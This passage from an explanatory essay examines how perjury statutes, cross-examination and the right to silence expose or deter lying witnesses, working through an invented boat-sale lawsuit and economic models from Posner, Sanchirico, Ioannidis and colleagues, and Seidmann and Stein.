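# Perjury penalties and cross-examination: how well trials catch lying witnesses

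## How courts test witnesses, and when a lie still pays

Most trials depend at least partly on testimony, which is what people say under oath that they saw, heard or did. The judge or jury who decides what happened (the fact-finder) was not there. Many witnesses are interested witnesses, meaning that they gain if the court believes one version of the facts, and some of them lie. Common-law countries such as the United States and England defend against this mainly with cross-examination and perjury law. In cross-examination, the side hurt by the testimony questions the witness. Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false statement under oath on a matter that could affect the outcome. Lawyers and economists disagree about how much honesty these defences produce. Their disagreement also bears on AI debate, a method of supervision in which AI systems argue opposing answers before a less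 knowledgeable judge.

### A witness on the stand

In an invented case, Keane, a boat dealer in Maine, sells a used fishing boat to Hart, who lives in Vermont. The engine fails within a month because its block is cracked. Hart sues in federal court for $90,000. Keane owes $40,000 of that under a written warranty, whether or not he knew about the crack. The other $50,000 depends on whether he knew about it and hid it. A mechanic told Keane about the crack in March, before the sale, but he intends to testify that he didn't know.

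Keane first swears or affirms that he will tell the truth. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* require the oath or affirmation to be in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". His own lawyer then questions him in direct examination. The lawyer should generally avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answers, so that the story comes from the witness. Keane says that the engine ran well and that nobody mentioned a crack.

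Hart's lawyer now cross-examines Keane. Leading questions are normal here, such as "The mechanic sent you an invoice on March 3, didn't he?" Her questions must stay within the subjects of the direct examination and matters that affect Keane's credibility, unless the judge allows more. She can ask about something Keane said earlier without first showing him a record of it. She can also ask about past dishonest acts, but if he denies them, she generally cannot bring in outside evidence to prove them unless they led to a conviction.

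Keane's lawyer then questions him again, which is called redirect. Keane explains that he paid the invoice without reading the second page. Witnesses can use redirect to clear up confusion or, if they are lying, to explain away a problem in their story.

Either side can also have the judge send the other witnesses out of the room, so that they cannot hear one another's testimony and adjust their own. But the rule exempts any party who is a natural person, so Keane, who has more to gain from a lie than anyone else in the courtroom, may hear Hart's whole case before he testifies.

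A recent change to the federal evidence rules makes a witness's earlier contradictory statements more useful in cross-examination. Suppose Keane's yard hand told Hart's investigator in May that the mechanic had warned Keane, and then swears at trial that nobody did. Under the old rule, the jury could use the unsworn remark to doubt the yard hand, but not as proof that the warning took place. An amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress in April, due to take effect on December 1, 2026, drops the requirement that the earlier statement be sworn to count as proof. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2025) explained that the drafters chose this because the witness who made both statements is in court, where the other side can question him about them and the jury can watch him try to explain.

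All this describes adversarial procedure, in which the opposing sides gather the evidence and question the witnesses. In court-led procedure, also called inquisitorial and common in continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. A court-led judge would study the file about the boat and ask Keane about the invoice herself, and Hart's lawyer would play a smaller part. An American judge will probably never hear of the invoice unless Hart's lawyer finds it. The difference is still one of degree, because American federal judges may also call and question witnesses. They do so to supplement the parties' work, and each party may cross-examine anyone the judge calls.

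### What counts as perjury

Two federal statutes cover lies like Keane's. The older and broader one, *Perjury generally* (18 U.S.C. § 1621), applies to anyone who has taken an oath before a competent tribunal, officer or person and "willfully" states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". The maximum prison term is five years.

Each element narrows the crime. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the statement must be false and the witness must know it, so confusion and faulty memory are not perjury. A statement is material if it could influence the decision, so Keane's denial would be material even if no juror believed it. An old rule of proof, the two-witness rule, also applies under Section 1621. Prosecutors need two independent witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and corroborating evidence. The mechanic's testimony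 alone would not be enough to convict Keane, but the mechanic's testimony and the invoice might be.

Congress added section 1623, *False declarations before grand jury or court*, in 1970 to make such cases easier to win. It covers only proceedings before or ancillary to a federal court or grand jury, including pretrial depositions. Prosecutors must prove that the witness lied "knowingly", a less demanding standard than "willfully", and the two-witness rule doesn't apply. The usual maximum is again five years, though it is now ten for proceedings connected with the foreign intelligence surveillance courts. Prosecutors can also win by showing that a witness made two sworn statements so contradictory that one must be false, without proving which. If Keane admitted at his deposition that he had read the invoice and denied it at trial, that could be enough to convict him, unless he believed each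 statement when he made it.

A witness can escape prosecution under Section 1623 by admitting the lie during the same proceeding, if the lie "has not substantially affected the proceeding, or it has not become manifest" that someone has exposed it or will. The "or" suggests that either condition is enough, but most courts have required both, according to the Congressional Research Service. If either were enough, Keane could lie, wait to see how cross-examination went, and retract after Hart's lawyer produced the invoice, as long as the lie had not yet substantially affected the proceeding. Under the majority reading, he has to retract before it is clear that the lie has been or will be exposed.

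Saying "I don't remember" doesn't fully protect a lying witness either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, from an archived manual for prosecutors, treats a false claim of forgetting as perjury. The government must prove that the witness once knew the fact and still remembered it on the stand. Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence, such as how recent the event was or how well the witness remembers other events from the same week, but this is still harder than disproving a flat denial.

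A more important limit comes from the case of Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company sought protection from its creditors in 1964. At a hearing two years later, a creditor's lawyer asked Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and drawn checks on it totaling more than $180,000. The lawyer did not follow up. A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in 1973.

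Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion in *Bronston v. United States* began with the wording of section 1621, which covers a witness who states what he does not believe, but not one who states something true that implies what he does not believe. The government argued that an unresponsive answer is especially misleading because a listener will assume it bears on the question. Burger replied that a lawyer who notices the mismatch can simply ask again. He also worried that if juries could convict on a guess about "intent to mislead", honest witnesses could be convicted because of clumsy questions, and some would prefer not to testify.

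The rule does not protect every misleading answer. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day but, when asked how often, said five. Burger doubted that this answer was technically true, because it responds to the question and the lawyer would have no reason to think it incomplete. Lower courts have since applied *Bronston* to section 1623 as well, but they mostly refuse to acquit a witness who understood a question when it was asked and found an ambiguity in it later.

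Keane could use the rule. Asked whether any mechanic ever told him about a crack, he might say that the yard's mechanic serviced the boat in April and found nothing wrong. If that is true and Hart's lawyer doesn't follow up, Keane has misled the court without committing perjury.

### When a lie pays

Burger could accept this result because he did not regard prosecution as "the sole, or even the primary, safeguard" against false testimony. He quoted Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political theorist, who had asked why France punished perjury with death while England used only the pillory. Montesquieu answered that an accused person in England could call his own witnesses, which gave him a remedy against false ones, but in France he could not. On this view, a severe penalty makes up for a weak test at trial. Montesquieu compared only two countries, which differed in many other ways,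 but the idea of a trade-off is sound enough to write down.

Exposing a lie is separate from sanctioning the witness. A lie is exposed when the judge or jury comes to disbelieve it during the trial. A sanction is a penalty imposed on the witness for false or inaccurate testimony, and under perjury law it requires a separate prosecution. Hart's lawyer can expose Keane without anyone ever charging him, which is the usual outcome because prosecutors bring few perjury cases. Keane can also be punished without being exposed at trial, if the jury believes him and the truth comes out a year later.

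Let *g* be what Keane gains if the court believes the lie, *x* the chance of exposure, *L* his loss if exposed, *q* the chance of punishment and *S* the sanction, in money. The lie pays when

(1 − *x*)*g* > *xL* + *qS*

The left side is the average gain from a lie that may fail. The right side is the average loss from exposure plus the average loss from punishment. The witness therefore gains on average from lying as long as *x* is below (*g* − *qS*)/(*g* + *L*).

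The formula assumes that Keane is risk-neutral, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500,000 is as bad to him as losing $500 for certain. Most people dread prison more than this implies. The formula measures gains and losses against telling the truth, so *L* is only the extra harm of being caught and excludes the $50,000 that an honest Keane would have paid anyway. It accounts for conscience only through a smaller *g*. It treats the sanction as a fixed sum, although some economists have proposed sanctions that vary with the testimony. It also treats *q*, the overall chance of punishment at the moment Keane decides to lie, as independent of *x*, but exposure probably makes a charge more likely.

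Suppose the lie is worth $50,000 to Keane, and exposure would cost him another $20,000 in legal fees and lost customers. The chance of punishment is 0.001, a figure chosen for illustration, and he would give $500,000 to avoid the sanction. That sum covers prison and lost earnings as well as a fine, which the Congressional Research Service says is generally capped for individuals under federal law at $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. The expected sanction *qS* is then $500, and lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 49,500/70,000, or about 71%.

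Raising the chance of punishment tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, lowers the threshold only from 70.7% to about 64%. Repealing the perjury statutes raises it by less than one percentage point. Doubling the sanction at the original chance of punishment lowers it to 70%, while doubling the loss from exposure lowers it much further, to 55%. The threat of prosecution would deter Keane without cross-examination only if the chance of punishment were 10%, a hundred times the starting figure.

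The inputs are invented and a frightened witness may greatly overestimate *q*, so this does not prove that perjury law is useless. It does show that when prosecution is rare, almost all the pressure on Keane to tell the truth comes from *x*, or strictly from what he believes *x* to be when he takes the stand. If he thinks that the mechanic has moved away and the invoice is lost, he will lie, however good Hart's lawyer turns out to be.

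### What a failed test proves

A jury that disbelieved every witness would expose every liar, but it would also reject every honest witness. Judging any method of detecting lies, whether it looks for contradictions under cross-examination or for a nervous manner, therefore requires two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of lying witnesses the method marks as lying, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest witnesses it marks as lying.

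Suppose that 20% of witnesses lie, and that a test flags 60% of the liars and 20% of the honest witnesses. Of 1,000 witnesses, 200 lie and 800 do not. The test flags 120 liars and 160 honest witnesses, so 43% of the 280 flagged witnesses are lying. Of the 720 it does not flag, 80 are lying, or 11%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that a witness is lying are 1 to 4. Liars fail the test three times as often as honest witnesses do, so a failure triples the odds to 3 to 4, and a witness who fails is still more likely to be honest than lying. In a group where half the witnesses lie, the same failure would mean a 75% chance of a lie. A fact-finder therefore needs to know how common lying is to judge how likely it is that a witness who fails the test is lying.

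A fact-finder who disbelieved every flagged witness would judge 760 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 800 for one who believed everybody. This comparison understates the test's value because it holds the number of liars fixed. If the court believed everybody, *x* would be zero, and many more witnesses would gain by lying.

If the court acts on every flag, Keane has a 60% chance of being exposed. That is below the 71% needed to deter him, so he lies and comes out $7,500 ahead on average. A dealer who had never heard about the crack would give the same testimony word for word, and the court would disbelieve him one time in five.

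## The case that cross-examination exposes liars

In 1904 the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Judges and lawyers still quote the line, but Wigmore wrote much less about how cross-examination uncovers the truth. He explained that it brings out facts that a witness left out during direct examination, including facts that make the witness less trustworthy. But Keane has every reason to keep leaving out the mechanic's warning when Hart's lawyer asks about it. Anyone defending Wigmore's claim has to explain why hostile questions would get more out of a liar than friendly ones did.

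### Lies that nobody tells

Witnesses rarely collapse under cross-examination, but that does not necessarily refute Wigmore. Posner (1999), then the chief judge of a federal appeals court, argued in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that collapses should be rare if cross-examination works. He reasoned that a lawyer who expects a witness to collapse will not call that witness, or will bring out the damaging facts on direct examination before the other side can. Critics who watch only what happens on the stand miss this deterrent effect and so undervalue cross-examination.

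Suppose 100 dealers would each deny knowing about a cracked engine if nobody could question them. Because they expect cross-examination, 80 of them settle or admit what they knew. The other 20 lie, and juries disbelieve five of them. Someone who watched every trial would see only five of 20 lies exposed, although 85 of the 100 intended lies were either never told or disbelieved. They would see the same result if only 20 dealers had ever meant to lie and cross-examination had deterred none of them. Posner's argument shows that a count of exposed lies cannot measure deterrence, but it doesn't show that the deterrence is large.

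Posner also explained how accurate trials deter wrongdoing itself. The expected penalty for breaking the law is the stakes multiplied by a guilty party's chance of losing the case minus an innocent party's chance. Questioning that discredited liars and honest witnesses equally would therefore have no deterrent effect. If a court disbelieves 60% of liars and 20% of honest witnesses, a dealer who hid the crack and lies about it loses an average of $30,000 of the disputed $50,000, while an accused dealer who never knew about any crack loses an average of $10,000. The penalty for hiding the crack is only the $20,000 difference, because honest dealers who are accused also lose the other $10,000.

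### Why lying is harder than remembering

Liars will fear cross-examination only if it threatens them more than it threatens honest witnesses. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*, offered a reason why it would. He compared a court with a buyer who heats metal to test whether it is gold. The test works only if the sign the buyer looks for appears with real gold and is expensive to fake.

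Most of the obvious tests of testimony fail one of these conditions. Lying under oath may leave a witness with only a bad conscience, which may matter less to him than $50,000. Once people treat a steady gaze as a sign of honesty, liars learn to hold one. A perjury sentence would be a harsh enough penalty, but somebody first has to work out who lied, which is what the test was supposed to show.

Sanchirico therefore looked at the detail and consistency of testimony. He called testimony detailed to the extent that someone could contradict it, and consistent if it contradicted neither itself nor any outside fact the other side could establish. Each added detail creates another chance of contradiction, so a story that is both detailed and consistent is hard to produce unless it is true.

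An honest witness mainly has to retrieve memories, which usually fit together and fit the outside facts because the events happened. A liar has to invent a story, memorize it and recall it on the stand. He also has to remember what really happened, so that his story doesn't contradict the evidence those events left. People do this badly because they can hold only about seven items in working memory, and only for some seconds. Sanchirico's argument depends on that weakness, because a witness with unlimited memory and foresight could lie as easily as tell the truth, and cross-examination would not expose him.

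### An alibi under questioning

Suppose the mechanic testifies that he showed Keane the crack at the boatyard at two o'clock on March 2, the day before he sent the invoice. Keane answers that he was in Portland at two, meeting a man who was selling a lobster boat. In fact Keane was at the yard all day.

Hart's lawyer asks Keane how he got to Portland, and he says that he drove. She asks which way he went. The turnpike takes 90 minutes but might have left a toll record, so he says he took the coast road, which takes two hours. She asks when he left, and he says noon. She asks whether he had eaten, and he says he stopped for half an hour on the way for chowder. Keane has now said that he left at noon, took the coast road, stopped for lunch and met the seller at two. Each answer looked safe when he gave it, and any three of these statements could be true together, but all four cannot.

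She then asks who the seller was. If Keane gives a name, she can look for the man. If he says he never got the name, she asks how they arranged to meet. If they spoke by phone, the call would appear on his bill. She asks who was looking after the yard. If Keane says he told the yard hand he was leaving, the yard hand can deny it. If he says he told nobody, she asks who signed for the delivery that came at three.

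The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of answers. Six answers form 15 pairs and 57 combinations of two or more, while twelve form 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations. Most of these combinations could never conflict, but Keane has to find the ones that might while the jury waits for his answer. He must also compare each answer with the outside facts, without knowing which of them Hart's lawyer can prove. A dealer who really went to Portland might misremember the road, but he doesn't have to check his answers for conflicts as he speaks.

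Keane could try to plan his answers in advance. Sanchirico calculated that if every answer allows three follow-up questions and every question has three possible answers, three rounds of questioning produce 729 possible sequences, containing 273 questions. This somewhat overstates the burden, because Keane chooses his own answers and needs only 39 for three rounds if he settles on one per question. But ten rounds would take more than 88,000 answers, and a cross-examination can easily last longer. Sanchirico pointed out that even the best chess players look only several moves ahead, even though chess has much stricter rules.

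A lie is easier to expose when two witnesses have to tell it. Suppose Keane's brother swears that he went to Portland with Keane. The brothers can agree beforehand on the road and the time, but not on the answer to a question neither expected, such as which of them paid for lunch. Their answers might both be plausible, but they would probably differ. This is why courts send witnesses out of the room while others testify. Parties are exempt from this rule, so Keane can listen to his brother and then match his answers, unless Hart's lawyer has questioned Keane under oath in a pretrial deposition.

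### The questioner's advantages

Sanchirico argued that the rules of procedure favor the questioner, so even a tired or careless lawyer has an advantage over an equally tired or careless liar. The lawyer can choose each question after hearing the last answer, whereas a teacher writing an exam has to fix the questions in advance. A student who has studied half the course may be lucky and get questions on that half. Keane can't expect such luck, because if his account of the drive is good, Hart's lawyer will drop the subject and try the phone call. She will spend most of her time on whatever he prepared least. Federal procedure does allow depositions in which someone reads out a list of questions written in advance, but lawyers rarely use them.

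Keane also has to commit to his story first. At his deposition he describes the trip to Portland without knowing what Hart's lawyer has found, and his answers go into a transcript. Hart's lawyer then has weeks or months to check that story, and she generally doesn't have to disclose evidence beforehand if she will use it only to attack his credibility. The federal rules also protect some of a lawyer's ability to surprise a witness. Their drafters dropped an English rule from *Queen Caroline's Case* (1820) that required a lawyer to show a witness his earlier written statement before asking about it, and they declined to make surprise a ground for excluding evidence.

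These advantages cost money. Hart may not want to pay for weeks of investigation when only $50,000 is in dispute, and Sanchirico acknowledged that in many civil cases the parties exchange little or no evidence before trial. His account fits best where the stakes are high or the damaging record is easy to find.

In conversation, Keane could change the subject or tell the other person to mind her own business. In court he must answer any proper question unless a legal privilege protects him, and a judge can fine or jail him if he refuses. He can still say that he doesn't remember. Sanchirico compared this to leaving an exam answer blank, because jurors know roughly what a person should remember and will mark him down. David Boies, the government's lead lawyer in its antitrust case against Microsoft, welcomed such answers from Bill Gates in a deposition. With a witness like that, he said, "you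 want to get him to say 'I don't know' a thousand times".

The same case shows how earlier statements limit what a witness can credibly say. The government alleged that Microsoft had met its rival Netscape in June 1995 to propose dividing the web browser market, with an investment in Netscape as an inducement. Gates testified that a subordinate had suggested investing and that he himself hadn't thought it made sense. The government then produced an email written before the meeting. By Sanchirico's account, Gates had proposed in that email using an investment to win Netscape's agreement. People write such messages long before they know there will be a lawsuit or which sentence will matter in it. The email damaged Gates's credibility, but some commentators thought such contradictions mattered little to the outcome because the government still had trouble proving that consumers had suffered.

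A witness's earlier silence can also count as a contradiction. If Keane never mentioned Portland when Hart first complained about the engine, Hart's lawyer can ask why Keane left out such a useful fact. To be safe, a liar would have to tell the false story whenever an honest person would have told the true one.

Fatigue is the most doubtful part of the argument. Sanchirico suggested that it hurts liars more, because tiredness interferes with working memory more than with recalling familiar facts. Late in a deposition, a lawyer can ask a morning question again in different words, and can let a rested colleague take over. But the research Sanchirico cited on fatigue concerned tasks such as monitoring cockpit instruments, not lying. Fatigue may also hurt an honest witness who is struggling to remember a distant afternoon. Since 2000, the federal rules have limited most depositions to one seven-hour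 day, which leaves lawyers less time to tire a witness.

### What coaching can and cannot supply

Lawyers prepare their witnesses, which critics call coaching. Keane's lawyer could spend two days questioning him as Hart's lawyer would, and notice that the drive leaves no time for chowder. By the trial, Keane might have a coherent story and good answers to the 50 most likely questions. If so, he would have done much of the hard part of lying before the jury saw him.

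Sanchirico accepted that rehearsal helps liars by giving them the main story, answers to foreseeable questions and warnings about awkward documents. But Keane must still invent an answer to any question that nobody foresaw, and remember it when a related question comes up an hour later. He must also recall the rehearsed story, which is harder than recognizing it when somebody else tells it. He may look at notes to refresh his memory but not read his evidence from them, and his own lawyer generally may not prompt him with leading questions in direct examination.

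Preparation also helps honest witnesses. Posner defended some of it because it can remind witnesses of true facts they had forgotten and help them explain what they remember. Psychologists have found that people often recall forgotten things when they try again after a break, and an honest dealer who rereads his calendar may recall the whole trip. Coaching therefore weakens cross-examination only if it helps liars more than honest witnesses. Sanchirico thought it generally doesn't, but he offered no measurements.

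Sanchirico relied partly on the rules about written notes. A judge may order a witness to hand over documents he used to prepare. In *Julian v. Raytheon* (1981), a federal court in Delaware ordered one side to disclose a binder its lawyers had compiled to prepare witnesses for depositions, although other courts have protected such material more strongly. A chart of possible questions and false answers would do Keane great harm if Hart's lawyer obtained it, while the lawyer can keep her own plan for questioning him secret. The rules do not cover conversation. Sanchirico argued that conversation helps honest witnesses more, because they may need only a reminder, while a liar needs written notes to work out a complicated story. This is plausible for an elaborate fraud but less so for a story about one afternoon in Portland.

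Sanchirico also argued that costly preparation deters wrongdoing even when it fools the jury, because the liar has to pay for it. The strength of that deterrent depends on the price. If Keane would gain $50,000 from a successful lie and lose $20,000 if exposed, each percentage point off the chance of exposure is worth $700 to him. Rehearsal that cost $15,000 and lowered that chance from 60% to 30% would save him $21,000 on average, so it would be worth buying. If it lowered the chance only to 45%, it would save him $10,500, which is less than it cost. Hart's lawyer can make the rehearsal less effective by preparing more thoroughly herself.

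### Liars who stay vague

Keane might avoid these contradictions by saying very little. He could claim that he was at home alone with the flu on March 2, which would give Hart's lawyer no toll, seller or phone call to investigate. A jury would have to decide how suspicious to be of such an answer.

In *Lie Detection*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022) used game theory to work out when vague answers would give liars away. They modelled the verifiability approach, a method from psychology that judges a statement by how many checkable details it contains. A detail is checkable if it describes something that the speaker did with an identifiable person, that such a person saw, or that technology recorded. "I was home alone" is clear, but it counts as vague because nobody can check it.

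In the model, a suspect knows whether he is guilty and the judge does not. Innocent suspects always give precise statements, while guilty suspects can invent a precise story or stay vague. The judge then convicts or acquits, either immediately or after checking the statement, which lowers the judge's payoff. A check gives the right result with probability *r*, which is higher for precise statements than for vague ones. Acquittal is worth 1 to the suspect and conviction 0. A suspect loses a further *π* if the judge convicts him after a check contradicts his statement, and a guilty suspect loses *λ* to the mental effort of inventing a precise story.

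Since only guilty suspects are vague, the judge convicts anyone who is vague, and that suspect gets 0. If the judge checked every precise statement and followed the result, a precise lie would on average give a guilty suspect

(1 − *r*) − *rπ* − *λ*

The first term is the chance that a faulty check clears him, the second is the expected penalty, and the third is the effort of lying. If the total is negative, constant checking would deter him. If checks are right 80% of the time and lying takes no effort, the penalty *π* must exceed 0.25, a quarter of the value of acquittal. *Lie detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) presented an earlier version of the model that left out effort. In that version, the penalty had to exceed the odds that the check is wrong, which are also 0.25 here.

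The judge will not check everything, because checking takes resources. If guilty suspects never lied, every precise statement would be true, so she would stop checking. They would then start to lie. When the condition for deterrence holds and inventing a story isn't too hard, the two sides settle into a pattern where some guilty suspects tell precise lies and the judge checks some precise statements.

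The table shows the model's solution for invented inputs. Half the suspects are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for either kind of wrong verdict, and each check lowers her payoff by 0.05. The effort of inventing a story lowers a guilty suspect's payoff by 0.1, and the penalty starts at 0.5.

| | Guilty suspects who give a precise story | Precise statements that come from innocent suspects | Precise statements the judge checks |
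|---|---|---|---|
| Checks right 80% of the time | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| Same checks, penalty doubled | 33% | 75% | 56% |
| Checks right 90% of the time, original penalty | 18% | 85% | 67% |

In the first row, a precise statement raises the probability of innocence from 50% to 75% before the judge has checked anything. More reliable checks reduce lying, but doubling the penalty doesn't, because the judge responds by checking less often. Ioannidis and colleagues found more generally that once the penalty is high enough for constant checking to deter lies, raising it further gives the judge no more useful information. This supports the view that courts should rely more on Hart's lawyer and the toll records than on longer perjury sentences.

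The result depends heavily on the assumption that innocent suspects are always precise. Some honest people were at home with the flu, and others can't remember an ordinary afternoon from two years ago. The model's judge would convict all of them. If many honest witnesses are vague, a jury should treat vagueness as weaker evidence of lying, which makes it safer for Keane to say little. The model's judge can also investigate, whereas American jurors mostly depend on the lawyers to do that.

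### What the evidence should show

If Sanchirico is right, good questioning should increase the share of liars who are caught by more than it increases the share of honest witnesses mistaken for liars. The difference should be greatest when the witness could not foresee the questions, when the questioner adapts them to his answers, and when she withholds her evidence until he has committed to a story. It should also appear when people judge from a written transcript, because the useful signs are in what the witness says. If unexpected questions trip up honest witnesses as often as liars, the theory's central claim is wrong.

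Coached liars should do well on questions they have rehearsed and noticeably worse on others, while coaching should help honest witnesses at least as much overall. The verifiability model implies that liars give fewer checkable details than honest people do, even when they know those details are being counted. This matters in court because lawyers will tell lying witnesses about the sign, which would be no use if it then disappeared.

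Posner's claim needs a different kind of test, because nobody can count the lies that witnesses chose not to tell. Researchers would have to compare how often people lie when they do and don't expect hostile questions. If the rates are the same, deterrence cannot explain why so few witnesses break down on the stand.

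## The case that a chance of exposure makes the guilty stay silent

Some people who fear cross-examination can stay silent, an option Posner left out when he assumed they would settle or admit the truth. Keane can't safely do that in Hart's lawsuit, because juries in American civil cases may hold a party's silence against him. If prosecutors charged him with fraud, he could refuse to answer police questions in custody and to testify at trial, and the jury would have to ignore both refusals. The Supreme Court set that rule for refusing to testify in *Griffin v. California* (1965) and for silence after a police warning in *Doyle v. Ohio* (1976).

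The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that a right to silence helped only criminals, because an innocent person's "most ardent wish" is to explain himself. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, accepted that innocent people nearly always talk, but argued that they are better off when guilty people stay silent.

### How one person's silence helps another

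Unlike the jurors, a dealer knows whether he hid a crack. If they may treat silence as an admission, a guilty dealer has to say something, and his best choice is to say what an innocent dealer would, that nobody told him about the crack. He takes a risk by committing himself before he learns what evidence the police hold, but silence would certainly hurt him. Jurors know that guilty dealers do this, so they discount every denial that nothing else confirms. This does not hurt an innocent dealer who can prove he was abroad that month, but one who has only his word may go to prison.

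If jurors must ignore silence, the guilty dealer can stay silent and leave the prosecution to prove its case with whatever evidence it already has. A lie might clear him, but it becomes further evidence of guilt if the police expose it. When exposure is likely enough, he prefers silence. The remaining denials then come mostly from innocent dealers, so jurors have good reason to believe them.

Seidmann, an economist, and Stein, a law professor, called the mixing of true and false denials "pooling". They compared it to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they will pay only an average price. The owner of a good car can refuse to sell at that price, but an innocent defendant can't withdraw from his trial.

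They considered two other ways to reduce false denials. One was to punish lying more heavily, but the penalty would have to far exceed the punishment for the original crime because many lies go undetected. The other was to reward confessions with shorter sentences, which would punish guilty people less than they deserve. They thought that letting guilty people stay silent would often have much smaller drawbacks.

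### A thousand accused dealers

Suppose prosecutors charge 1,000 dealers with hiding cracks, and 800 of them are guilty. In each case a mechanic tries to remember whom he warned. His evidence incriminates 40% of the guilty dealers and, by mistake, 5% of the innocent ones. The police also check each dealer's story, exposing half of all false denials and never contradicting a true one. Jurors convict when they are at least 90% sure of guilt, and nobody confesses because the discount for doing so is too small.

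If jurors may hold silence against a defendant, all 1,000 dealers deny the charge. The mechanics incriminate 320 guilty dealers and 10 innocent ones, and the police expose the lies of 160 of these guilty dealers. That leaves 170 incriminated dealers whose denials the police have not disproved. Of these, 160 are guilty, so the jurors are 94% sure that each one is guilty and convict all 170, including the 10 innocent dealers. They acquit the 240 guilty dealers whom neither the mechanics nor the police caught.

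If jurors must ignore a dealer's silence, they judge him on the mechanic's evidence alone. A guilty dealer then goes free 60% of the time if he stays silent, but at most 50% of the time if he lies. All the guilty dealers therefore stay silent, and every remaining denial is true. When a dealer denies guilt but the evidence incriminates him, the jurors' estimate of the chance that he is guilty falls from 94% to zero, and the 10 innocent dealers go free.

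This result requires a lie to be more likely to be exposed than a silent defendant is to be convicted on the other evidence, which has a 40% chance here. (The earlier condition for a profitable lie compared lying with telling the truth rather than with silence.) Suppose the police expose only 30% of false denials. If jurors believed every denial that wasn't exposed, a liar would go free 70% of the time, so some guilty dealers would lie again. Jurors would then become suspicious and convict some of the incriminated dealers who deny the charge. In equilibrium, lying and silence would each free a guilty dealer 60% of the time, and about 320 of the 800 would lie.

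| Chance of exposing a false denial | Innocent dealers convicted if silence counts against them | Innocent dealers convicted if jurors ignore silence | Guilty dealers acquitted if silence counts against them | Guilty dealers acquitted if jurors ignore silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 432 | 480 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 336 | 480 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 240 | 480 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 160 | 480 |

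As the chance that police expose a lie falls below 40%, the benefit to innocent dealers shrinks, and it reaches zero if police never expose one. The benefit also disappears when the chance is above about 72%, because so few false denials survive that jurors acquit every dealer whose story holds up, even if all the guilty lie. In that range Bentham was correct, because the right to silence frees guilty dealers and helps nobody else.

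### How many guilty people go free

In Seidmann and Stein's own example, a witness has met the suspect once, either at the crime or on one of three innocent occasions. The witness never lies but may be unable to tell the crime from one of those occasions. A guilty suspect doesn't know which occasion that is, so he has to guess which false story will match what the witness says.

In their example, if the circumstantial evidence puts the probability of guilt below 9/13 (about 69%), the right to silence helps only the guilty. Above 27/35 (about 77%), the right changes nothing, because a silent suspect would be convicted anyway. Between those figures, it protects the innocent suspect whose meeting the witness most easily confuses with the crime. It reduces that suspect's chance of conviction from one in eight to zero, but doubles a guilty suspect's chance of acquittal from 7/24 to 7/12.

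These figures imply that, among 1,000 suspects with a 75% probability of guilt, the right would save about eight innocent people and free about 219 more guilty ones. The jurors in the example consider one wrongful conviction as bad as nine wrongful acquittals, so by their own standard the right does more harm than good.

Seidmann and Stein acknowledged that the right to silence lowers social welfare in this kind of model, but they pointed to another model in which it raises welfare. In that model, some suspects have committed a felony and others only a misdemeanor. The felons stay silent, so jurors can believe the minor offenders who confess. Without the right, felons would confess to the misdemeanor too, and jurors might stop believing anyone who did. The claim that the right protects some innocent people is therefore better supported than the claim that it improves verdicts overall.

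### What happened when England changed the rule

Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, modeled the argument as a game in which suspects know whether they are guilty but not what witnesses have reported. He found that the right to silence can reduce wrongful convictions of people who tell the police the truth. It may also lower the overall conviction rate without changing the confession rate.

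The theory's prediction about confessions helps distinguish it from its rivals. Weakening the right to silence should produce more confessions if guilty people who stay silent would otherwise have confessed, and more denials if they would otherwise have lied. Seidmann reported that the best data reject the competing models but not his own.

England provided a test in 1994, when Parliament allowed courts to hold a suspect's silence against him in some circumstances. Seidmann and Stein compared two studies of police interviews at the same eight stations, one before the change and one after. The share of suspects who answered no questions fell from 10% to 6%, and the share who refused to answer some fell from 13% to 10%. The confession rate did not change significantly. Some officers said they were just hearing more "flannel", a British word for evasive talk.

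This fits the prediction that silence replaces lies more than it replaces confessions. But the studies recorded what suspects said, and nobody established how many of the extra denials were false. The studies also didn't measure whether jurors became less willing to believe innocent people, which is how the change was supposed to do harm.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. In the United States, the police cleared a smaller share of serious crimes after *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) required them to warn suspects of their rights. Seidmann and Stein treated this as a sign that convictions fell, although a cleared crime does not always lead to a conviction. After Singapore curtailed the right to silence, confessions fell and denials rose. The rise in denials fits the basic theory, but the fall in confessions fits only the version with both felons and minor offenders.

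### When innocent people should stay silent

All of this assumes that the evidence never contradicts a true story. But innocent people forget dates, and a neighbor who could confirm an alibi may remember the wrong evening. In *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, Leshem (2009) models an innocent suspect whose true statement may look false, and who can therefore be safer staying silent.

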